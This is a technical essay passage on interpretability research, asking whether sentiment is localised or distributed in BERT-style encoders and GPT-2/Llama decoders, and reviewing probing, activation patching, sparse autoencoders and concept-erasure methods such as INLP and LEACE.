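# Is sentiment localised in encoder language models, or spread across heuristics?

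## Sentiment, language models and what it means for a concept to be localised

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Most readers would call the film review "The film was not bad at all" mildly positive, although its only strong opinion word, "bad", is negative. Replacing "bad" with the positive word "good" makes the review negative.

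Film reviews are the standard test material. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) describes the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as 10,662 one-sentence reviews in which people labelled every phrase as well as every sentence, so "bad" and "not bad at all" can have different labels. SST-2 merges the finer grades into positive and negative and leaves out the neutral cases. The same study also used 25,000 labelled reviews, most of them several sentences long, from the other common dataset, IMDb (Internet Movie Database). A long review tends to repeat its verdict, so a crude program that only counts opinion words has many to count, but it would misread a phrase like "not bad at all".

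Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict words in text, label such reviews accurately, and researchers can read the sentiment of a review from most of a model's layers. Neither fact shows how the model arrives at its label. It might compute a single internal value for the sentiment of the whole sentence and use that to choose the label. Or it might add up many word-level cues held in different places, with separate corrections for common phrases like "not bad".

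### From the sentence to a label

The models at issue are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer splits the sentence into tokens (here roughly the words and the full stop) and turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in the base version of BERT and in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer then revises the vectors in two steps. An attention block moves information between positions. It contains several heads, and each head computes a weighted sum for position *i*:

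$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position *j*, $V$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. After that an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_i^{\ell} + \text{MLP}_i^{\ell}$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. BERT rescales the total after each addition, while GPT-2 rescales only the copy that each block takes in, but this difference doesn't affect what follows. For the model to represent "not bad" as praise, some head has to combine information from the two words, either by copying something from "not" to the position of "bad" or by copying from both to a third position. An MLP cannot do this on its own because it works on one position at a time.

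In an encoder such as BERT, the sum runs over every position, so "not" and "bad" can each draw on the other. The tokeniser puts a special token, [CLS], in front of the sentence. To make a sentiment classifier, as *PLEX* (2025) describes, developers add a classification layer on top of the final [CLS] vector and train the whole model further on labelled reviews. The classification layer has no other input, so what the encoder extracts from "not bad at all" affects the label only if it reaches [CLS] by the last layer.

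A decoder such as GPT-2 restricts the sum to positions up to and including *i*, so the vector at "not" cannot contain information from "bad", which comes later. Only the last token's vector can draw on the entire text, so the readout comes from there rather than from a token at the front. Tigges and colleagues wrapped each SST review in a prompt ending with "Review Sentiment:" and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. They also followed 27 short negated examples, such as "Don't doubt it", through the smallest GPT-2. They fitted a scale from negative to positive to its activations. On this scale, the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96 to 100 per cent of the examples, depending on the fitting method. So in a decoder, the vector at "bad" plausibly starts out negative and turns positive in later layers. This does not yet establish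 that the model's answer depends on these activations.

The architectures therefore differ in where they can represent sentiment. In an encoder, the position of "not" could in principle hold the sentiment of the whole sentence, which is impossible in a decoder however it is trained.

### Four senses of "localised"

A concept is localised when a small, named part of the model carries most of the concept's effect, and distributed when no small part does. This definition depends on what counts as a part. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units researchers have used, from full layers down to single neurons and directions. For sentiment, there are four kinds of claim to distinguish.

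A claim about a layer places a computation at a particular depth, for instance that the model combines "not" and "bad" at layer 5. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) makes such a claim about emotion, a concept related to sentiment. Swapping activations had its largest effect at layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small decoder, which the paper interprets as a sign that the layer specialises in emotion. Swapping three or five adjacent layers at once worked better than swapping one, so no single layer accounted for the whole effect.

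Other claims place sentiment at a token position, such as [CLS] or the full stop. The strictest version names one position at one layer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) tested that version on eight tasks given to a decoder by example, including sentiment. It averaged the activations for one task at the last token of the examples and wrote the average into a prompt for another task, at each of 28 layers in turn. This failed to transfer the identity of the task, but the paper did not try to transfer the difference between positive and negative sentiment.

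A concept can also be localised in components, meaning attention heads or neurons. BERT-base has 144 heads, and its vectors have 768 coordinates, each of which Mueller and colleagues would call a neuron. *Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024) compared how well single neurons and whole layers encode linguistic features in BERT, fitting a separate model to each of the 768 neurons in each of 12 layers. The whole-layer models did better overall, but from layer 4 upwards a growing number of exceptional single neurons came close, so the same network can hold both local and distributed codes.

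The last kind of claim concerns a direction, meaning a unit vector *d* for which the projection $h \cdot d$ is high for positive text and low for negative text. Tigges and colleagues argue for localisation in this sense. A direction usually mixes all 768 coordinates, so sentiment can be confined to one direction and still be spread over every neuron. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers can test neurons one by one, but finding a direction that does not line up with a neuron takes an extra tool, such as a trained classifier, which brings its own assumptions.

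None of these claims implies another. For example, a single direction might carry sentiment at every position and in every layer. We can therefore only say whether sentiment is localised after specifying the unit, such as a direction, a position or a layer.

### Concept or heuristic

What information in a model represents is a separate question from where it is located. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The cause might be an internal concept of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group, and they expect the concept to generalise more robustly. Similarly, a model with a concept of sentiment has an internal quantity that tracks the sentiment of the sentence as a whole, whereas a model with a surface heuristic applies a rule to easily detected cues, such as counting "bad" towards negative. The heuristic is a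 shortcut when the cue doesn't express sentiment and merely happens to go with one label in the training data, as an actor's name might.

People often run the two distinctions together, as if finding one place meant finding the concept and finding many meant finding heuristics. All four combinations are possible:

| | Localised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept** | One direction is positive for "not bad at all" and its paraphrases, and reversing it reverses the label. | Many heads in many layers add to a value that follows the meaning of the sentence, and no small group of them reverses the label. |
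| **Heuristic** | One neuron responds to "bad" and lowers the score; silencing it corrects the error on "not bad at all". | Hundreds of neurons each respond to different opinion words, and the label follows their sum. |

The table's examples are hypothetical, and a real system can fit more than one cell. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes the arithmetic of language models to a "bag of heuristics" and matches individual neurons to individual rules. The ability to do arithmetic is therefore spread across a set of rules that are each localised.

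The step from "one direction" to "the concept" is especially weak in a fine-tuned encoder. Suppose the classification layer is linear, with weights $w_{+}$ and $w_{-}$ for the two labels. Its score for positive minus its score for negative is then

$$(w_{+} - w_{-}) \cdot h_{\text{[CLS]}} + \text{constant}$$

One direction in the classifier's input decides the label by construction. This is true whether the model handles negation or only counts opinion words, since a count is also a single number. (BERT usually has one more small layer before the classifier, so the argument applies to that layer's output.) A sentiment direction is informative when it appears earlier in the model, or when it correctly tracks sentiment in sentences where counting opinion words fails.

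"Not bad at all" is such a sentence, but it isn't enough by itself, because a model could have learned "not bad" as a stock phrase and still fail on "Nobody could call this film bad." The difference between having many heuristics and having a concept is probably one of degree, and only tests on a range of constructions can show where a model falls. Such tests help determine which row of the table a model belongs in, but determining the column requires experiments inside the model.

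### Reading, deleting and swapping activations

The oldest of these tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's frozen activations, which it reads without changing. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model *f* maps a text *x* to an output, $f_\ell(x)$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, and the probe *g* maps $f_\ell(x)$ to some property, here sentiment. A common choice of probe is logistic regression, which gives the probability of "positive" as $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot h})$, where $h = f_\ell(x)$. Its weight vector *w*, scaled to length 1, is a candidate sentiment direction. If the probe succeeds, sentiment is decodable at that layer. Belinkov stresses that researchers train *f* and *g* separately, so a successful probe establishes a correlation but not whether *f* uses the information.

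Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a toy network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit exactly equals the sum of the first two, so a probe on it would recover that sum perfectly, but the unit's output weight is zero, so it has no effect on the network's output.

To show that a model causally uses some information, we have to change that information and observe the effect on the output. Ablation does this by setting a component's activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Ablating along a unit direction *d* removes only the activation's projection onto *d*, turning *h* into $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$, or replaces that projection with its average. Ablation results can be ambiguous because a component may do several jobs. If ablating a head breaks the answer on "not bad at all", the head may have handled sentiment, negation, or something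 more general, such as English word order.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, describes it as three passes through the model. For the film reviews, the first pass runs "not bad" and stores the activations, the second runs "not good" for comparison, and the third runs "not good" again with a chosen activation overwritten by the stored one. Since the two sentences differ by one word, the patch can only trace the effects of that word. A component that merely carries the identity of "bad" will therefore pass the test, even if it does not combine "bad" with "not". Tracing the negation requires a pair that keeps "bad" and changes "not".

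The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), the model's score for positive minus its score for negative. In a two-label classifier it fixes the probability of "positive" exactly, as $1/(1+e^{-\text{LD}})$. Tigges and colleagues prefer it to accuracy because it registers shifts too small to change the label. Researchers often rescale it into a restoration score:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

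For example, if "not bad" scored +3, "not good" scored −2 and the patched run scored +1, restoration would be 3/5, or 0.6. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using different metrics or ways of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations, though it tested only decoders of up to 6 billion parameters.

The direction of patching also matters, because a distributed concept can look absent in one direction and present in the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes the two. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Suppose a head needs both a signal for "not" and a signal for "bad", and the corrupted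 sentence contains neither word. Restoring only one signal does not restore the answer, but damaging either one in the clean run breaks it. If the two signals are redundant instead, restoring either one is enough, and damaging only one leaves the answer unchanged.

### What a patch at a whole layer can establish

The simplest version of patching swaps the whole residual stream at one layer, but this is useless for locating anything.

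Let $H_\ell(x)$ be the table of all vectors after layer $\ell$, one row per token. Each layer takes only the previous table as its input, so $H_{\ell+1} = T_{\ell+1}(H_\ell)$, and the label comes from a readout *R* applied to the last table, $H_L$. Hence, for any layer $\ell$,

$$f(x) = R\big(T_L(\dots T_{\ell+1}(H_\ell(x)))\big)$$

If we run the model on $x'$, "not good", and replace $H_\ell(x')$ with $H_\ell(x)$ from "not bad", every later step operates on $H_\ell(x)$ alone. The output is therefore exactly $f(x)$, and restoration is 1 at every layer, however the model represents sentiment. This requires that the two inputs have the same number of tokens and the same attention mask, that the model runs without randomness, and that no connection carries the input past layer $\ell$. Standard BERT and GPT-2 classifiers meet these conditions.

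Some apparent evidence for distributed representations is therefore uninformative. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) patched the full residual stream of a transformer for tabular data and recovered about 100 per cent of the prediction at every layer. This result is consistent with a "highly distributed" representation, as they say, but equally consistent with a perfectly localised one. Only their patches of single attention heads bear on the question. The same recovery at every layer may also come from a bug. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) traces uniform recovery above the theoretical ceiling in one model to an indexing error that injected nearly final activations at every layer.

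A claim about a layer therefore needs a patch restricted by position, component or direction. The most common choice is to patch only the readout token, but this creates a second problem. Before the first layer, the readout token is the same in both runs ([CLS] in the encoder, the last token of the prompt in the decoder), so patching it changes nothing and restoration is 0. After the last layer, the label depends on that token alone, so restoration is 1. In any model that tells the two reviews apart, restoration must go from 0 to 1 across the layers, whether the model uses a concept or counts words. Restoration need not rise at every layer, but the method favours later ones. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component patched at a given depth has already received clean input from everything below it.

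For the word that differs, "bad" or "good", the values at the two ends are reversed. Patching it before the first layer is equivalent to changing the sentence, so restoration is 1. After the last layer, the model no longer uses that position, so restoration is 0. The informative result is where the two curves cross. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) makes this comparison explicitly by overwriting either the last token alone or every token but the last.

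*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives an example of information crossing from one token position to another, in a task where changing a name changes which description is correct. Patching the name's position restored 0.93 of the effect at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, then 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24. On the same prompts, patching a later marker token restored the full effect by layer 16. The steep drop is evidence of a transfer within a few layers, but patching the marker in the top layers was bound to work if the answer is read there. *For What Reason?* (2026) found a similar transfer in a LLaMA model that had to distinguish "so" from "yet". Patching the connective affected the decision in the early to middle layers, while patching the full layer output at the final token did little until about layer 15, where it flipped the decision.

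The built-in advantage of late layers affects evidence about sentiment. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched the smallest GPT-2 layer by layer on 8,000 sentence pairs that depend on negation, sarcasm and other context. The summed effect was 6.7 times as large at the last layer as at the first, and Hatua concluded that GPT-2 integrates context mainly in its last four layers. But Hatua measured sentiment with a linear probe on the final layer. If a patch includes the vector the probe reads, its effect will be largest at the last layer wherever the integration happens. The description of these tests doesn't say which token positions were patched, so the objection remains open. One of the pairs also contrasts "wasn't bad at all", followed by "actually decent", with "wasn't good at all, actually disappointing". A word counter could tell these apart by "decent" and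 "disappointing", without processing the negation.

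## What can be read from each layer: probing studies

Probing avoids the late-layer bias of patching because a probe changes nothing inside the model. Researchers run the reviews through the model once, store the vectors after every layer, and train a separate classifier on each layer's vectors, which gives an accuracy for each layer. However, in two of the early layer-by-layer tables for BERT and sentiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model while training the classifier, so the accuracies don't show what can be read from the layers of an unchanged model.

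### The probe and what it has to beat

Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the vector that stands for review *x* at layer $\ell$. It can be the vector at [CLS], the vector at the last token, or an average over all tokens. With a constant $b_\ell$ added, the logistic-regression probe is $P_\ell(\text{positive}\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell(x)+b_\ell)})$. Training chooses $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\ell(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2$$

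over *n* reviews with correct labels $y_i$. The first term penalises low probabilities for the correct label and the second keeps the weights small. Researchers then score the probe on reviews that it hasn't seen, where guessing gets 50 per cent if the two labels are equally common.

A probe with 768 weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of 769 reviews, including a random one. So a good fit to the training data means little, and even accuracy on new data may partly reflect what the probe has learned for itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their example was part-of-speech tagging. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the procedure, the researcher first assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and then relabels the whole corpus with these tags.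 "Walk" might become a preposition everywhere. A probe can learn this by memorising words, but knowledge of grammar is no help. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that, on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. This selectivity is a reason to prefer logistic regression for probing.

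Selectivity is itself disputed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a random labelling can't already be present in the representation. I think the objection is right for word-level tags, because if a vector encodes which word it belongs to, it already determines that word's tag under any fixed assignment.

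Controls are harder to design for sentiment, because each label applies to a whole review and reviews rarely repeat. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, built its control by shuffling the labels at random. Shuffled review labels would have no pattern for a probe to learn, so every probe would score about 50 per cent on new reviews, and selectivity would just be accuracy on the real labels minus 50 points. A more demanding control would give each word a random score and label each review by the sum of its words' scores.

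A word baseline is more useful here. It trains the same probe on vectors that contain no context, such as the average of static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, point out that "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" then have the same average, so the probe can't use word order. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) shows how much a word baseline can matter in a task about question types. In English, the best layer of a frozen encoder reached 97.3 per cent, compared with 83.6 per cent for a linear classifier on weighted word counts. In Arabic, the encoder reached 85.7 per cent, below the 90.9 per cent achieved with word counts.

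For sentiment, *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) applies one protocol to eleven frozen text encoders and, as a baseline, to GloVe, a set of static word embeddings. It compares the encoders with one another but does not compare the layers within them.

### The 2019 tables: how much depth training needs

Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, attached a classifier to each of BERT-base's twelve layers in turn, fine-tuned the model on 25,000 IMDb reviews and tested it on another 25,000. Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, did much the same with 4,845 sentences from financial news, which annotators had labelled positive, negative or neutral according to the likely effect on a company's share price. Error fell with depth in both studies:

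| Blocks below the classifier | Sun and colleagues, IMDb error (%) | Araci, financial news error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.07 | 24 |
| 2 | 9.81 | 22 |
| 4 | 8.66 | 20 |
| 6 | 6.83 | 18 |
| 8 | 6.41 | 17 |
| 10 | 5.70 | 17 |
| 12 | 5.42 | 14 |

Sun and colleagues number their layers from 0 to 11, so the first row is their "layer 0". If the classifier read [CLS], as it does in their standard set-up, the figure in that row must come from the output of the first block, not from the word embeddings. Before the first block, the [CLS] vector is identical for every review, so the error would be 50 per cent.

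This makes it a fairly good estimate of what words can do on their own. In the first block, each attention head gives [CLS] a weighted sum of the vectors $V u_j$, with the weights

$$a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot K u_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot K u_m)}$$

where $u_j$ is the embedding of the word at position *j* together with a code for its position, *K* is a learned matrix like *V*, and *q* is the same for every review. What a word contributes depends on the word and its position but not on its neighbours, except that the denominator rescales all the weights together. So [CLS] receives twelve weighted averages of isolated words, one per head, and the MLP that follows has only these to work with. It can register that a review contains both "not" and "bad", but it has little means of telling whether "not" applies to "bad". The second block is the first in which [CLS] can read from a position where "bad"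 has already absorbed "not".

On IMDb, something close to a weighted word count labels about 89 per cent of reviews correctly. Eleven more blocks roughly halve the number of errors, from about 2,770 of the 25,000 test reviews to about 1,360. Six blocks are enough for three quarters of this improvement, and adding the twelfth corrects only about ten more reviews.

In the financial data, always answering "neutral" would be right 59.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy is 76 per cent with one block and 86 per cent with twelve. The most common failure Araci describes is on sentences that require arithmetic. For example, the full model gave a negative label to a sentence reporting that a loss had fallen from 2.2 million euros to 0.3 million, which is good news.

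Both tables measure how much depth a model needs when trained for this task. They do not show what BERT's layers contain, because training altered the blocks beneath the classifier. A classifier at layer 4 sits on a four-block model trained for sentiment, and a classifier at layer 12 sits on a model three times as deep. Araci gives the larger size of the trained model as one possible reason for the better results. Neither study tested how well a probe would do at layer 6 of the finished twelve-block classifier.

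### Frozen encoders

Araci also trained the classification layer alone, with all of BERT frozen. Accuracy was 52 per cent, worse than always answering "neutral". I doubt this is strong evidence that the last [CLS] vector of pre-trained BERT contains no readable sentiment. Some 3,100 training sentences in batches of 64 give about 290 updates over six epochs, and the stated learning rate of 0.00002 suits small adjustments to a pre-trained network, so a new layer with random weights would barely have started to learn. Training the last block as well raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but this result again does not separate the sentiment information already in BERT from what training added.

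Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, come closer to a probe of frozen layers. Their dataset has 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Besides fine-tuning BERT on it, they froze BERT and let the classifier learn how much to draw on each layer. The method, which they took from earlier work on BERT, replaces the vector of a single layer with a weighted mix:

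$$h_{\text{mix}}(x)=\sum_\ell s_\ell\, h_\ell(x),\qquad s_\ell=\frac{e^{c_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{c_m}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers $c_\ell$ along with the classifier, and the formula turns them into weights that add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$\text{centre of gravity}=\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$$

The result was 6.19. Equal weights would give 6 if the count runs from the embeddings (0) to the last block (12), or 6.5 if it covers only the twelve blocks, so 6.19 is about what equal weights would produce. Putting all the weight on layer 6, or splitting it between the bottom and top layers, would give almost the same value. But Demszky and colleagues also plotted the individual weights and concluded that all layers were similarly important.

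Flat weights can arise without a distributed code for emotion in at least two ways. Each layer adds to the running total it receives, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, and a classifier that can get it from any of them gains little by favouring one. Training may also start from equal weights and leave them unchanged because changing them wouldn't improve the results. The flat weights do count against the idea that emotion becomes readable in BERT only at one layer, but they can't show which layers the model would use. Erasure tests are needed for that.

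There is even less evidence for newer encoders. A search of arXiv found no layer-by-layer study of sentiment in ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT. The closest study is *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which looked for rhetorical questions in the [CLS] vector of ModernBERT-large. It used the difference between the two classes' average vectors as a direction and scored it by AUROC, the chance (in per cent) that a random example of one class ranks above a random example of the other. Guessing would score 50. On one dataset, the score peaked at 64.8 at layer 17 and then declined, while on the other it stayed between 67.8 and 69.9 across all layers. The decoders in the study scored higher. The paper suggests that the cues may be spread across tokens instead of collected in [CLS]. The same might be true of sentiment, but nobody seems to have tested this.

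### LLaMA: the best layer depends on which token the probe reads

The most detailed recent results come from decoders. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed three frozen Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of combining each review's token vectors into one. They concluded that positive and negative sentiment is most concentrated in the middle layers.

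That conclusion fits the probes that read only the last token. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, these did best on SST-2 at layer 14. But the probes that pooled all the tokens, for example by averaging them, did just as well near the bottom of the two larger models:

| Model and dataset | Last token only | Pooled, early layer | Pooled, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SST-2 | 95.22% (layer 13) | 95.94% (layer 5) | 95.77% (layer 12) |
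| 3B, IMDb | 91.77% (layer 13) | 95.23% (layer 4) | 95.22% (layer 14) |
| 8B, SST-2 | 95.33% (layer 14) | 96.05% (layer 3) | 95.99% (layer 14) |
| 8B, IMDb | 92.73% (layer 11) | 95.79% (layer 4) | 95.76% (layer 16) |

The gap between layers 3 and 14 of the 8B model amounts to one sentence out of the 1,821 in the SST-2 test set. (The 1B model is different. Its best pooled probes sat at layers 8 to 10 of 16.)

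A likely explanation is that sentiment is readable at the opinion words within a few layers but takes several more to reach the last token, the only position these probes read. If so, the peak in the middle layers shows when the information reaches that position, and is little evidence of where the model computes it. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Its sentiment classifiers for the frozen 3B model learned which tokens and layers to use, and they consistently beat simple pooling, though a more flexible classifier is also more able to learn the task itself.

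The high scores should be discounted somewhat. Di Palma and colleagues rank combinations of classifier, pooling method and layer by their accuracy on the test set, and list the best. For the 8B model, they have 2,304 combinations to choose from (twelve classifiers, six pooling methods and 32 layers), so the top scores will partly reflect luck. Their most successful pooling method joins the average, maximum and minimum of the token vectors. For the 8B model, this produces 12,288 numbers per sentence, more than the 6,920 training sentences in SST-2. A control task would have been useful here, but they report neither a control task nor a baseline of static word embeddings.

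Their results for six emotions, including joy, anger and fear, suggest what the missing baseline might have shown. In the 8B model, the best probe used layer 0, which in their notation is the output of the first block. It scored 86.85 per cent, compared with 87.65 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a strong encoder. A probe on the last token alone did not exceed 68.85 per cent at any layer. So almost everything that any model in the comparison could extract was available after one block, as long as the probe used all the words.

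A model's answers could also be less accurate than a probe on its activations. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the 1B model for the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, it was right 72 per cent of the time, while a probe reached 94.5 per cent. A layer where sentiment is easy to probe can also be a poor place to steer the model from.

### Looking for a polarity feature in BERT

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of features from the activations. It is a small network that rewrites each vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original from the list. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the entries $z_i$:

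$$\text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The hope is that each entry will respond to one recognisable thing.

In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) trained autoencoders with 1,024 features on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT-base, before and after fine-tuning on IMDb and two other datasets. For each layer, he plotted the values of the three features that varied most, token by token, for a few test sentences. Before fine-tuning, the layer-12 feature responded similarly to most words. After fine-tuning, it responded strongly to a sentence about a predictable plot and terrible acting, and hardly at all to one about an unpredictable plot and brilliant acting. Nadipalli concludes that layer 12 of the fine-tuned model encodes polarity.

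The example is suggestive, but a feature that detected the word "terrible" would behave the same way. The two sentences differ in the words a word counter would use, and the paper doesn't describe a negated sentence or measure how well the feature separates the reviews in a test set. Layers 3 and 6 are candidates too. In the fine-tuned model, polarity affected the feature values at layer 3, and the layer-6 feature responded more to negative words. The study left out nine layers, so it can't show where polarity first appears.

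Nadipalli also compared each layer's average activation vector before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors were almost parallel in the early layers and diverged in the later ones, especially beyond layer 10, which he takes as a sign that early layers keep their general content. But an average over a dataset can hide the change that matters for sentiment. If fine-tuning moves positive reviews one way and negative reviews equally far the other way, the average doesn't change. This might be why the similarity score at layer 3 stayed near 1 even though the features there changed visibly.

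Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) conclude more specifically, in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, that BERT consolidates meaning at layer 8. They used the length of a token's vector, $\lVert h_i\rVert$, to measure how strongly the model represents that token in 732 sentences. They had chosen layer 8 beforehand, because earlier work placed the transition from syntax to meaning around there, and the main analysis covers no other layer. So the study cannot show that sentiment sits at layer 8. Vector length is also unsuited to locating sentiment, since "brilliant" and "terrible" can have vectors of the same length pointing in opposite directions. The only comparison with layer 9 uses one question about the prime minister of Canada, and the paper gives two different layer-8 values for the question mark in it, 10.9 and 19.8.

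### What the words give and what depth adds

For a comparison from grammar, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained probes on the averaged token vectors from every layer of frozen BERT. The probes identified the tense of the main verb with more than 82 per cent accuracy at every layer, relying most on word endings such as "-ed" and "-s". Only probes on the upper half of the network could detect well that two neighbouring words had been swapped. A property that depends on how words are arranged therefore takes several layers to appear, unlike one visible in single tokens, which can be read at any depth.

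Sentiment seems to be signalled mostly by individual words, at least on the usual datasets. The fine-tuned BERT of Demszky and colleagues did best on emotions with an obvious marker. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 on gratitude, marked by "thanks", and 0.80 on amusement, marked by "lol". It scored 0 on grief, which has few typical words, though grief was also the rarest label.

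I estimate that word identity alone gets a classifier to about 89 per cent on IMDb, compared with 94.6 for fine-tuned BERT-base at full depth, and to about 76 per cent on financial news, compared with 86. Both estimates rest on the one-block models, in which fine-tuning had adapted the word vectors to the task. A baseline with static word vectors on the same reviews would better isolate the effect of word identity. Part of the remaining five to ten points may also come from the deeper model's greater capacity rather than better handling of phrases like "not bad at all".

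These results do not show that depth matters little for sentiment, because they are averages over ordinary reviews and reflect composition only as far as those reviews require it. If the sentiment of one review in twenty depended on a negation or a contrast, a classifier that only counted words but got every other review right would lose at most five points of accuracy, which is about the difference between the first and last blocks on IMDb.

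## Removing and swapping sentiment inside BERT-style encoders

Even if a probe can read sentiment from layer 6 of BERT, layers 7 to 12 may not use that information. Concept erasure tests more directly whether they do. Researchers find the part of the activations that lets a probe separate positive from negative text, delete it, run the rest of the model and measure how much the output changes. It is hard to delete sentiment without also deleting other information.

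### Three ways to erase a binary concept

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the component of the activations along the classifier's weight vector, so that this classifier can no longer predict the concept. It repeats these steps with a new classifier trained on the altered activations, until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

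One round of removal is rarely enough, because a classifier's weights may capture only part of the difference between the classes. Suppose positive reviews have higher values on two coordinates and the classifier relies mostly on one of them. After the first removal, the classes still differ on the other coordinate, which the next classifier will use.

Mean projection avoids the repeated training. It averages the activations of all positive reviews ($\mu_+$) and of all negative reviews ($\mu_-$), and removes the direction that joins the two averages, $\delta=\mu_+-\mu_-$:

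$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot\delta}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta$$

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) starts from a condition that the altered activations have to meet, which is zero covariance with the label. Let *z* be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let *p* be the share of positive reviews. From the definition of covariance,

$$\text{Cov}(h',z)=p(1-p)\,(\mu'_+-\mu'_-)$$

where $\mu'_+$ and $\mu'_-$ are the class averages after the change. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages coincide. Before erasure they differ only along $\delta$, so it is enough to shift activations along that one direction, even in a space of 768 dimensions. A concept with more than two classes has more averages to align and generally needs more directions.

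Equal averages defeat linear probes for a simple reason. The probe's score $w\cdot h'+b$ now has the same average for both classes. The logistic loss is convex, so giving every review its class's average score cannot increase the total loss. A probe that gives every review the same score therefore does at least as well as any other linear probe. (The guarantee concerns the loss. Accuracy can still be slightly above chance if one class has a skewed distribution.)

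For a binary concept, mean projection also makes the averages coincide. What LEACE adds is a smaller change to the activations. With $\mu$ as the overall average and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, its formula for two classes reduces to

$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction averages $1-p$ over positive reviews and $-p$ over negative ones, so the subtraction moves both class averages to $\mu$. Mean projection removes everything along $\delta$, including variation unrelated to the label. LEACE uses the other coordinates to estimate how much of it is related to the label, so it subtracts less on average.

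None of these methods removes a concept completely. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that INLP and LEACE hide a concept only from linear probes, so a nonlinear probe can still recover it. For example, suppose the positive reviews sit at +2 and −2 along some direction, and the negative ones at +1 and −1. Both classes average zero, but the distance from zero separates them perfectly. The MLP blocks above the erased layer are nonlinear, so they might recover sentiment in the same way. If erasing sentiment at layer 6 changes nothing, the model may not use it there, or later layers may have rebuilt it.

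A second problem affects all three methods. The vector $\delta$ contains every average difference between positive and negative reviews. If the positive reviews in a dataset mention one actor more often, the actor's name is part of the "sentiment direction", and erasing that direction removes this shortcut along with the sentiment.

### Amnesic probing on BERT and its re-evaluation

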